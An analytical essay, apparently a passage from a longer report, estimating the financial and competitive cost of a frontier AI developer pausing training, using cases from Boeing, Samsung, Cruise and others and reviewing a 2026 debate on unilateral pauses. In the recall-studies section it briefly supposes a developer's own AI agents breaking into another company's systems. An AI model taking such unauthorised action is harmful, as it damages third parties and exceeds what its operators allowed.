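Airlines couldn't easily switch to another manufacturer. Boeing and Airbus make about 90% of the world's commercial aircraft, and analysts quoted by Fortune (2024) said Airbus was running at capacity. At the end of 2019, Boeing still had orders for more than 5,400 planes, almost seven years of deliveries at its 2018 pace. Airbus was also wary of exploiting the crisis, partly because both companies depend on public trust in flying, according to Dawn's *Why Airbus isn’t pouncing on Boeing’s 737 MAX turmoil*.

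Boeing's recovery is still incomplete. It delivered 600 planes in 2025, compared with 793 for Airbus, although AIAA's *Boeing Delivers 600 Jets in 2025, Marking Strongest Year Since 2018* (2026) reports that Boeing won more net orders than Airbus for the first time in seven years. A panel blew off a 737 MAX in January 2024 and workers went on strike later that year. Both events slowed the company again, so the earlier grounding did not cause all of the remaining gap.

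### Returning to a market that has moved on

Samsung's case is closer to AI because phone makers replace their best models every year. Samsung began selling the Galaxy Note 7 in August 2016, recalled it in September because batteries caught fire, and ended production in October after replacement phones caught fire too. Its mobile operating profit fell from 4.32 trillion won in the second quarter to 0.1 trillion in the third, according to Android Authority's *The Note 7 wiped out Samsung's mobile profit in Q3* (2016). Samsung (2016) expected the lost sales to cost it about 3.5 trillion won ($3 billion) more over the next two quarters.

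Huawei introduced a substitute, the large-screen Mate 9, within a month of Samsung's withdrawal (Gartner, 2017). Some customers had a reason to stay with Samsung, since moving to an iPhone meant learning a different system, but they could also choose from many other Android phones. Chinese makers were already gaining market share before the fires.

Estimates of how quickly Samsung recovered differ. *Samsung Is Back Atop the Smartphone Market* (Reisinger, 2017) cites figures from the research firm TrendForce that show Samsung's share rising from 18.5% to 26.1% in one quarter. Gartner (2017), which counts sales to users, puts the share in the later quarter at 20.7%, down from 23.3% a year earlier. Comparing the same quarter across years is safer, because Apple's new iPhones always depress Samsung's share at the end of the year. On that basis, Gartner (2018) found that Samsung had recovered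 little a year after the withdrawal.

Samsung made a record operating profit of 14.53 trillion won in the third quarter of 2017, but mainly because of memory chips, a separate business from the product it had halted.

Uber's case most closely resembles a training pause in form because the company stopped development rather than sales. In March 2018, one of its self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber suspended tests in every city, and Arizona banned the company's tests a week later. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, its cars drove only a short loop at low speed. That same month, Alphabet's Waymo started a paid self-driving service near Phoenix, with staff still at the wheel.

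The suspension had no visible effect on Uber's revenue, which came from rides with human drivers and grew by more than 40% in 2018. In April 2019 Toyota, its supplier Denso and SoftBank still agreed to invest $1 billion in the self-driving unit at a valuation of $7.25 billion. But in December 2020 Uber handed the unit to a rival, Aurora, in a deal that valued the unit at about $4 billion, and invested $400 million in Aurora. The pandemic had hurt Uber's main business by then, and the unit had technical and legal troubles from before the accident, so the suspension was at most one of several causes.

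General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, had a worse outcome. In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another vehicle had hit her. Regulators accused the company of withholding details, and California suspended its license. Cruise then stopped its driverless cars everywhere. Fortune (2024) calls that halt voluntary, which is true only outside California.

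GM's executives said for more than a year that Cruise's robotaxis would return (Mathews, 2024, *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise*). But in December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding them, citing the time and money needed to expand (GM, 2024). Waymo had meanwhile grown from about 10,000 rides a week in mid-2023 to 150,000 in October 2024, so Cruise would have returned to face a rival that was much larger and had far more driving experience than before.

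The halt probably hastened Cruise's end, but GM had other reasons to close it. Cruise had run up more than $10 billion in operating losses on less than $500 million of revenue since 2016, according to KQED. GM spent $1.7 billion on it in 2024 and expected to save about $1 billion a year by stopping, IoT World Today reports. The charge for closing Cruise was $0.5 billion, small beside GM's adjusted profit of $14.9 billion that year. GM could easily have paid for a longer recovery but decided it wasn't worth the cost.

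Waymo's halts in 2026 have been much narrower. California barred its driverless cars from freeways on November 11, after several entered a construction closure, and Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Fortune reported that month that its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Waymo could keep earning money and collecting driving data while it fixed the problem. The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic are more like this than like Cruise's complete stop.

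### Giving up a small part of the business

CVS, an American pharmacy chain, announced in February 2014 that it would stop selling tobacco, and did so that September. It expected to lose about $2 billion in annual sales, according to Chain Store Age. Tobacco made up $1.5 billion of this, and the rest was other goods that smokers bought on the same visits. A developer that withdraws one model could also lose related sales.

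PBS repeats a claim that CVS's decision would reduce earnings by 17 cents a share, "or 40%". That percentage is about ten times too high. CVS's adjusted earnings were $4.49 a share in 2014, so 17 cents was less than 4%.

CVS Health (2016) attributes the company's 10% revenue growth in 2015 mainly to pharmacy services and acquisitions, not to the tobacco decision, which is often mistakenly given the credit. At comparable stores, sales outside the pharmacy counter fell by 5.0%, though they would have been about flat if tobacco were excluded from the earlier year's figures. The lost sales did not come back, and Drug Store News reported that most tobacco buyers seemed to have moved to convenience stores and gas stations.

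CVS also hoped to gain trust, especially from doctors. It won a lot of new business managing prescription plans in the following years, but nobody can say how much of that was due to ending cigarette sales. The case shows that a diversified company can absorb a voluntary loss of 1% or 2% of its revenue, but it is little evidence of what happens to a company that halts its main product.

IBM gave up even less when it stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition. It never published the product's revenue, which was apparently small. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress of the decision in June 2020, citing concerns about mass surveillance and racial profiling. Within three days of his statement, Amazon had suspended police use of its own facial recognition software for a year, and Microsoft had said it would not sell such software to American police until a federal law governed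 it.

Rivals can evidently follow a unilateral halt quickly, at least when public pressure is strong and little money is at stake. Frontier training would involve less public pressure and more money. IBM's exit was also limited. In 2023 it agreed to build a biometric system for the British government that included face matching, though the company said this was not general-purpose facial recognition.

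### What studies of many recalls found

A recall usually costs shareholders more than the company spends on it. Jarrell and Peltzman studied car and drug recalls and found that share prices fell by much more than the direct costs could explain, according to Maloney's summary in *Brand Names* (1999). Customers and dealers may trust the company less afterward, and investors expect this to reduce future sales. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) reexamined the car recalls and found much weaker effects, so the result is less certain for cars than for drugs.

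Mitchell (1989), in *The Impact of External Parties on Brand-Name Capital*, found that Johnson & Johnson's stock market losses in the Tylenol case also far exceeded its direct costs. Dowdell, Govindaraj and Jain (1992), in *The Tylenol Incident, Ensuing Regulation, and Stock Prices*, estimated the loss at about 29% of the company's value, or $2.31 billion. The share price fell by only about 15% in the first days. Much of the difference is probably because the whole market rose strongly that autumn, and an event study includes the gains that shareholders missed.

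Maloney and Mitchell found that airline crashes led to large losses when the airline was at fault, but little or no reaction when it wasn't. Insurance rates rose only after the at-fault crashes, which suggests that investors were responding to a real change in risk. If a developer paused because its own agents had broken into another company's systems, the developer would be at fault. A precautionary delay like Anthropic's has no direct equivalent in these studies.

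Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009), in *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?*, compared American companies that recalled consumer products proactively with companies that waited, and found that share prices fell more for the proactive companies. They suggest that investors took swift action as a sign that the problem was serious. Investors might read a sudden training pause the same way. The study measured short-term share prices, so it can't show which strategy was better for the companies in the long run.

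Rivals sometimes gain from a competitor's trouble and sometimes share it:

- **Aircraft:** Around eight incidents with Boeing planes in the first half of 2024, Boeing's shares fell while those of Airbus and Embraer rose.
- **Painkillers:** The shares of 28 other drug companies fell in the period after the poisonings, as the government prepared packaging rules for the whole industry. Dowdell and colleagues put the average loss at about $310 million.
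- **Toys:** Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012) found that after a wave of toy recalls in 2007, manufacturers with no recalls of their own also lost sales.

The outcome probably depends on whether customers and officials see the fault as one company's or the whole industry's. If a developer pauses because its own model misbehaved, rivals can offer theirs as an alternative. If it pauses because it has found a danger common to all frontier models, its announcement may lead to regulation that slows rivals too. The developer would then fall less far behind, but it can't count on such regulation when it decides to pause.

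### How a frontier developer compares

| | Tylenol | Samsung | Boeing | Cruise | Standalone frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did an outsider cause the problem? | Yes | No | No | No, though another driver hit the pedestrian first | Usually not |
| Could customers switch quickly? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Many could |
| Did the owner have other income? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very little |
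| Was the product improving fast? | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, very fast |
| Share of the loss recovered | 79% in a year | 14% in a year | 75% in five years | None | Unknown |

Boeing's halt was longer than Cruise's or Uber's, yet Boeing kept its business, so length alone doesn't predict whether a firm recovers. How far rivals advance during the halt is a more useful measure. At the frontier of AI, rivals would advance about 2.7 index points during a ten-week halt like Tylenol's, and about 16 during a halt of almost 14 months like Cruise's.

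A frontier developer is closer to Samsung than to Boeing in how easily its customers can switch to a rival, since many already pay one and few have long contracts. A chip shortage gives developers some of the protection that Airbus's full factories gave Boeing, but it would weaken as new data centers open.

Other income kept these companies in business, but they didn't always keep the product they had halted. GM had plenty of money and still closed Cruise. Google or Meta could likewise decide after a long pause that catching up was too expensive. Anthropic and OpenAI would probably try harder to recover, but they would have less money to do it.

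A long pause would probably cost a developer more than the Tylenol recall cost Johnson & Johnson, mainly because AI models improve so quickly. The capsules that returned in late 1982 contained the same drug in a safer package and competed against much the same painkillers. A model held back for a year would compete with models trained in the meantime, so the developer would need a better model than it had originally planned to regain the same rank.

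The Cruise and Uber halts are therefore the closest comparisons to a long training pause, and Samsung's is a useful intermediate case. But Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit were still years from profit, whereas during a pause Anthropic and OpenAI could keep selling products that bring in billions of dollars a month. For a pause of a few weeks, Waymo is probably the better comparison, because it stopped one activity and kept the rest of its business running.

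### Why famous recoveries can mislead

Business schools remember Tylenol because its recovery was surprising. An investment banker told Time in 1983 that "shrewd advertising executives" had expected the brand name never to recover. The case would hardly have become famous if most brands recovered from such a crisis. Tylenol's recovery after 2010 was less successful and gets far less attention.

Failures can go unrecorded. A small company that withdraws its only product may close without publishing accounts, and nobody writes a case study about it, which makes halts look safer than they are. Short, cheap halts are also easy to miss, because a factory that stops for two weeks and loses no customers rarely makes the news. Leaving these out makes halts look more dangerous than they are.

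The cases here are well known too, and eight are too few to establish how much each factor matters. Several factors also occur together. Cruise, for example, was at fault, faced a fast-improving rival and lost its license, so we can't tell which problem was decisive in its closure. A fairer sample would start from a regulator's complete list of recalls, as Chen and colleagues did, and then follow each product's market share for several years.

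## Adding up the cost for a pause of days, months and a year

An 11-day halt of all frontier training would probably cost a company like Anthropic no more than about half a billion dollars. A three-month halt of pretraining could cost from almost nothing to about $13 billion, and a year without capability research could cost more than $60 billion. These estimates combine losses of revenue, growth, equipment and staff, and start from Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion. They exclude lost competitive position, which is measured separately in months of capability.

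### Three pauses compared

Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | 11 days: low | 11 days: high | Three months: low | Three months: high | Twelve months: low | Twelve months: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months behind a better rival (assumed) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Revenue lost | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 15.3 |
| Growth forgone, before subtracting compute | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 52.1 |
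| Idle equipment | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 27.1 | 27.1 |
| Staff | 0 | under 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 6.8 |
| Offsets | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.9 | −2.2 | −15.9 | −9.9 |
| **Net cost** | **0** | **0.5** | **0** | **13** | **17** | **64** |
| Capability lost, in months | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 12 | 13 |

Growth forgone and idle equipment overlap, so the net cost includes only the larger of the two. The other assumptions are:

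- **Time behind:** In the low cases, the pause starts just after a strong release. Such a lead typically lasts 103 days, so a rival gets ahead only during the year-long pause. In the high cases, restarting takes as long as the halt itself. The count ends after twelve months behind, because Anthropic's growth beyond that is guesswork.
- **Revenue and growth:** In the high cases, existing revenue falls by 4% a month and would otherwise have grown by 13.6%. In the low cases the rates are 2.5% and 5%. Rivals take half of the growth in both.
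- **Equipment:** The two shorter halts leave $10 million to $30 million of compute idle each day. The year-long one idles about $74 million a day, which is all of Anthropic's research compute except the 6% that goes to safety.
- **Staff:** The low cases include extra departures only in the year-long pause. The high cases count five years' salary for each replacement, and the year-long one adds $5 billion of bonuses for people who stay.
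- **Offsets:** Each dollar of lost sales saves about 15 cents in serving costs. In the shorter low cases, other work on the freed machines is worth their rent. In the year-long low case, Anthropic lets its short-term compute contracts lapse after three months, which saves $15 billion.
- **Capability:** A halt of pretraining stops between 6% and 60% of progress. The three-month and twelve-month high cases also assume a year of research at 90% of normal speed after the restart, for lack of chips or staff.

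The high cost estimate for the 11-day halt is about three days of Anthropic's revenue, and for the three-month halt it is about 75% of one quarter's revenue. For the year-long pause, it is about a quarter of the company's $250 billion in reserves. Anthropic could afford even that, but would then have much less money for catching up.

In the cheapest version of the year-long pause, Anthropic might end the year with about $3.5 billion more cash than if it had not paused. It would lose about $13 billion in sales but save more than that on compute and serving costs. Research spending takes time to bring in sales, so the accounts for the pause year can look healthy even though the company will have nothing new to sell the year after.

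The estimates leave out customers who stay with a rival after the developer catches up, which would raise the cost, and any gain in trust or accident prevented by the pause, which would lower it. OpenAI earns less than Anthropic, so it would probably lose fewer dollars of sales in the same pause. But it would need new investors to fund a year-long pause, and would have to raise that money while falling further behind.

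### What changes the result most

Three assumptions account for most of the uncertainty in the three-month halt. The table changes one at a time in the high case.

| Change | Net cost |
|---|---|
| None | $12.7 billion |
| Three months behind a rival instead of six | $4.1 billion |
| Revenue would have grown by 5% a month instead of 13.6% | $6.8 billion |
| Rivals take a quarter of the growth instead of half | $8.4 billion |
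| Existing revenue falls by 2.5% a month instead of 4% | $11.3 billion |
| No extra staff leave | $12.5 billion |

The cost depends most on how long the developer stays behind its competitors. It depends little on how quickly existing customers leave, because a company growing this fast has more to lose in new sales than in existing ones. Staff losses add very little direct cost, but losing the few people who can run pretraining could keep the developer behind for longer and so raise the total a lot.

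Longer pauses cost more per day. In the high cases, the daily cost averages $50 million for the 11-day halt, $140 million for the three-month halt and $176 million for the year-long halt. Losses accumulate once a rival is ahead, because customers who leave in the first month are still gone in the sixth. Anthropic would lose about $0.2 billion of existing revenue in its first month behind and about $2.2 billion in its twelfth.

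Beyond three months, the cost rises more nearly in proportion to the length of the pause, partly because the estimate stops counting losses after the developer has been behind for twelve months. Even without that cutoff, the cost would eventually level off, because a developer that has lost most of its new business has less to lose from each further month. A company might also give up, as General Motors did with Cruise, and another month of pausing would then cost it very little because it would already have lost the business.

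### The November dispute over stopping alone

In the fall of 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander published "Against SURA", an essay criticizing the strategy he calls "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition, under which a company worried about AI must stop even if it expects the race to continue, and its worried employees should quit whatever their role. Alexander says the strategy has "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

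Alexander is concerned that a company would lose its lead over competitors, not that it would lose revenue. He prefers a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. Plan C covers all other cases. As Vitalik Buterin (2026) summarizes it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the companies most concerned with safety widen their lead over the others, then pause together just before AI becomes dangerously capable. They use the lead to make one system safe and release it shortly before the other companies catch up. A company that stops today would have no lead left to use later. Alexander doesn't seem to assume that the company would stop selling its products. In his earlier dialogue, Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter of a pause points out that existing chatbots could keep running.

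*Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, argues that monitoring and delays cost money, so a company needs a lead and some market power to afford them. If the leaders paused, Decker expects the companies behind them to catch up and the whole industry to take more risks. That worry is reasonable for a year-long pause, but an 11-day halt would hardly change what a company with Anthropic's reserves can afford.

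The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander is attacking the weakest version of the idea. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a limited pause in which a company would stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its small capability experiments too. The company would define the pause in terms of its own teams and existing work, which would be less disruptive than a definition negotiated with rivals. It would move the affected staff to alignment and products, and resume training if the pause didn't lead others to stop.

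Each of these choices reduces a different loss:

| Design | What stops | What staff do | When training resumes | Closest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SURA, as Alexander defines it | Development of more capable AI | Worried employees quit | No plan | Twelve months, high, or worse |
| Irving's narrower version | Frontier training runs | Move to alignment and products | If rivals don't follow | Three months |
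| Irving's wider version | Small capability experiments too | Move to alignment and products | If rivals don't follow | Between three and twelve months |
| Anthropic's November delay | One pretraining run | More than 100 move to safety and security | January, unless extended | Below three months |

Moving staff to products probably saves more money than it appears to, because it keeps people who might otherwise leave and gives customers improvements while they wait for a better model. Anthropic did the opposite in the summer, when it stopped its product teams from developing new features. It could therefore have paused more cheaply under Irving's design. But products and alignment compete for staff. An engineer who moves to alignment does nothing directly for sales, and a company that moves nearly everyone to products makes less progress on safety during its pause.

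Mowshowitz takes a position between the two. He accepts that SURA would hurt Plan C if companies carried it out in full, but expects reasonable forms of it to help even Plan C on balance. The estimates fit the part of his view about how far a pause sets a company back. A company that stops for a few weeks gives up little of the lead Alexander wants to preserve, while one that stops for a year gives up all of it.

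Buterin's objection to Plan C is mainly moral. Every side in a conflict believes it is the right one, and he thinks racing ahead because "we are the good guys" leads to ruin if everyone does it. If every developer races to build a lead for later, there is also a chance that none may get far enough ahead to have one. The lead a company gives up by pausing now would then be worth less than Alexander supposes, and the pause would cost less.

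*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic will probably end up with less than a month of usable lead. That would cover an 11-day halt, but not a long safety effort at the critical moment.

In a reply to Buterin quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander's first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. Anthropic would lose much less from the second option than from pausing alone, because OpenAI is the only rival close enough to pass it quickly. If both halted pretraining for three months, the nearest competitor would probably be Google, which was months behind in early November but has since released a better model. Alexander accepts that the companies might fail to agree.

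### Would the front-runner change?

Anthropic has conceded that pausing alone would "change who the front-runner is". Whether that is true depends on how long the pause lasts.

An 11-day halt probably would not cause a frontier developer to lose its lead. None of the twelve record-setting models on the Epoch Capabilities Index up to April 2026 lost first place to another company within 11 days. OpenAI and Anthropic are nearly level now, so the lead could change hands during such a halt, but the most likely cause would be a model that OpenAI had finished before the halt began.

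For a three-month halt of pretraining, Anthropic's warning is reasonable but far from certain. Rivals passed four of those twelve models within three months. If CA23 is right and Anthropic's lead is at most a month, Anthropic would keep it only if pretraining supplies less than a third of its progress. Lifland's simulation implies a share of about 6%, which would leave Anthropic ahead, while a share of 60% would put it about three weeks behind. No developer has published the real share, and the simulation is probably optimistic.

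The statement is almost certainly true after a year without capability research. Rivals passed all twelve record models within a year. At the recent pace, Anthropic would fall 14 index points behind, about twice as far as Meta was behind the leader in August.

A Chinese developer would take longer than OpenAI to pass Anthropic. *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026) argues that the American companies could slow down together for a month without losing their lead over China. According to a reply to that post, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on October 23, scored 162 on the index, a score GPT-5.5 Pro had passed six months earlier. If that gap holds, Anthropic could halt pretraining for three months and stay ahead of Moonshot, even if it fell behind OpenAI.

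Losing first place also costs less than Anthropic's wording may suggest, since both Anthropic and OpenAI have kept growing while a rival led.

### What a return clause can save

A return clause is a promise to resume training if rivals don't stop. It could limit the cost of a pause to something like the three-month estimate, but only if the company can act on it quickly:

**Time lost = length of the halt + time to judge how rivals have responded + time to restart**

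Suppose a company halts pretraining for three months, takes another month to decide that nobody has followed, and needs two months to restart. It loses six months, at an estimated cost of $12.7 billion. If it could decide and restart at once, the cost would be closer to $4.1 billion, so on these assumptions the two delays triple the cost.

Restarting can be slow, as OpenAI found in August, and moving staff can add to the delay. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of people indefinitely to safety and security work, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, are now following them. If Anthropic needed these staff back to restart a run, it would have to interrupt the safety work that justified the pause.

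The evidence for restarting may also be unclear. A rival can praise restraint and keep training, or delay one run and expand another. A company with a return clause would have to decide, for example, whether OpenAI's November 30 call for shared limits counted as following its example. New releases wouldn't show whether a rival had paused either, because a model released during a three-month pause may have finished training before the pause began.

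Irving makes a related point against Alexander. He argues that a promise to pause if others do is not simply an easier version of pausing, because it requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, which companies seldom do. But Irving's own return clause has much the same weakness, since a company that struggles to tell whether its rivals will stop will also struggle to confirm that they have stopped.

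A fixed end date would remove much of the ambiguity. The company could say that it will resume after three months unless named rivals have announced halts that outsiders can check. Customers would then have less reason to leave, which would lower the cost of the pause. But rivals would also know the date, so they could more easily ignore the pause and wait for it to end.

In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that investment in AI depends on momentum and would be hard to revive after a general pause. Pausing alone could hurt a company more than a general pause would, because investors could put their money into its rivals instead.

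*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) calls it a blunder to halt AI progress and resume later from a worse position, and prefers adjusting the speed of development. For a single company, this is a strong objection to a year-long pause but a weak one to an 11-day pause, which would hardly worsen the company's position.

But a company doesn't have to resume at full speed. Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research, try to negotiate an international slowdown, and, if the talks fail, resume as slowly as it can without losing to China. A company could follow the same rule with its closest rival, but with a lead of a month or less, Anthropic would have to resume at nearly full speed to stay ahead of OpenAI.
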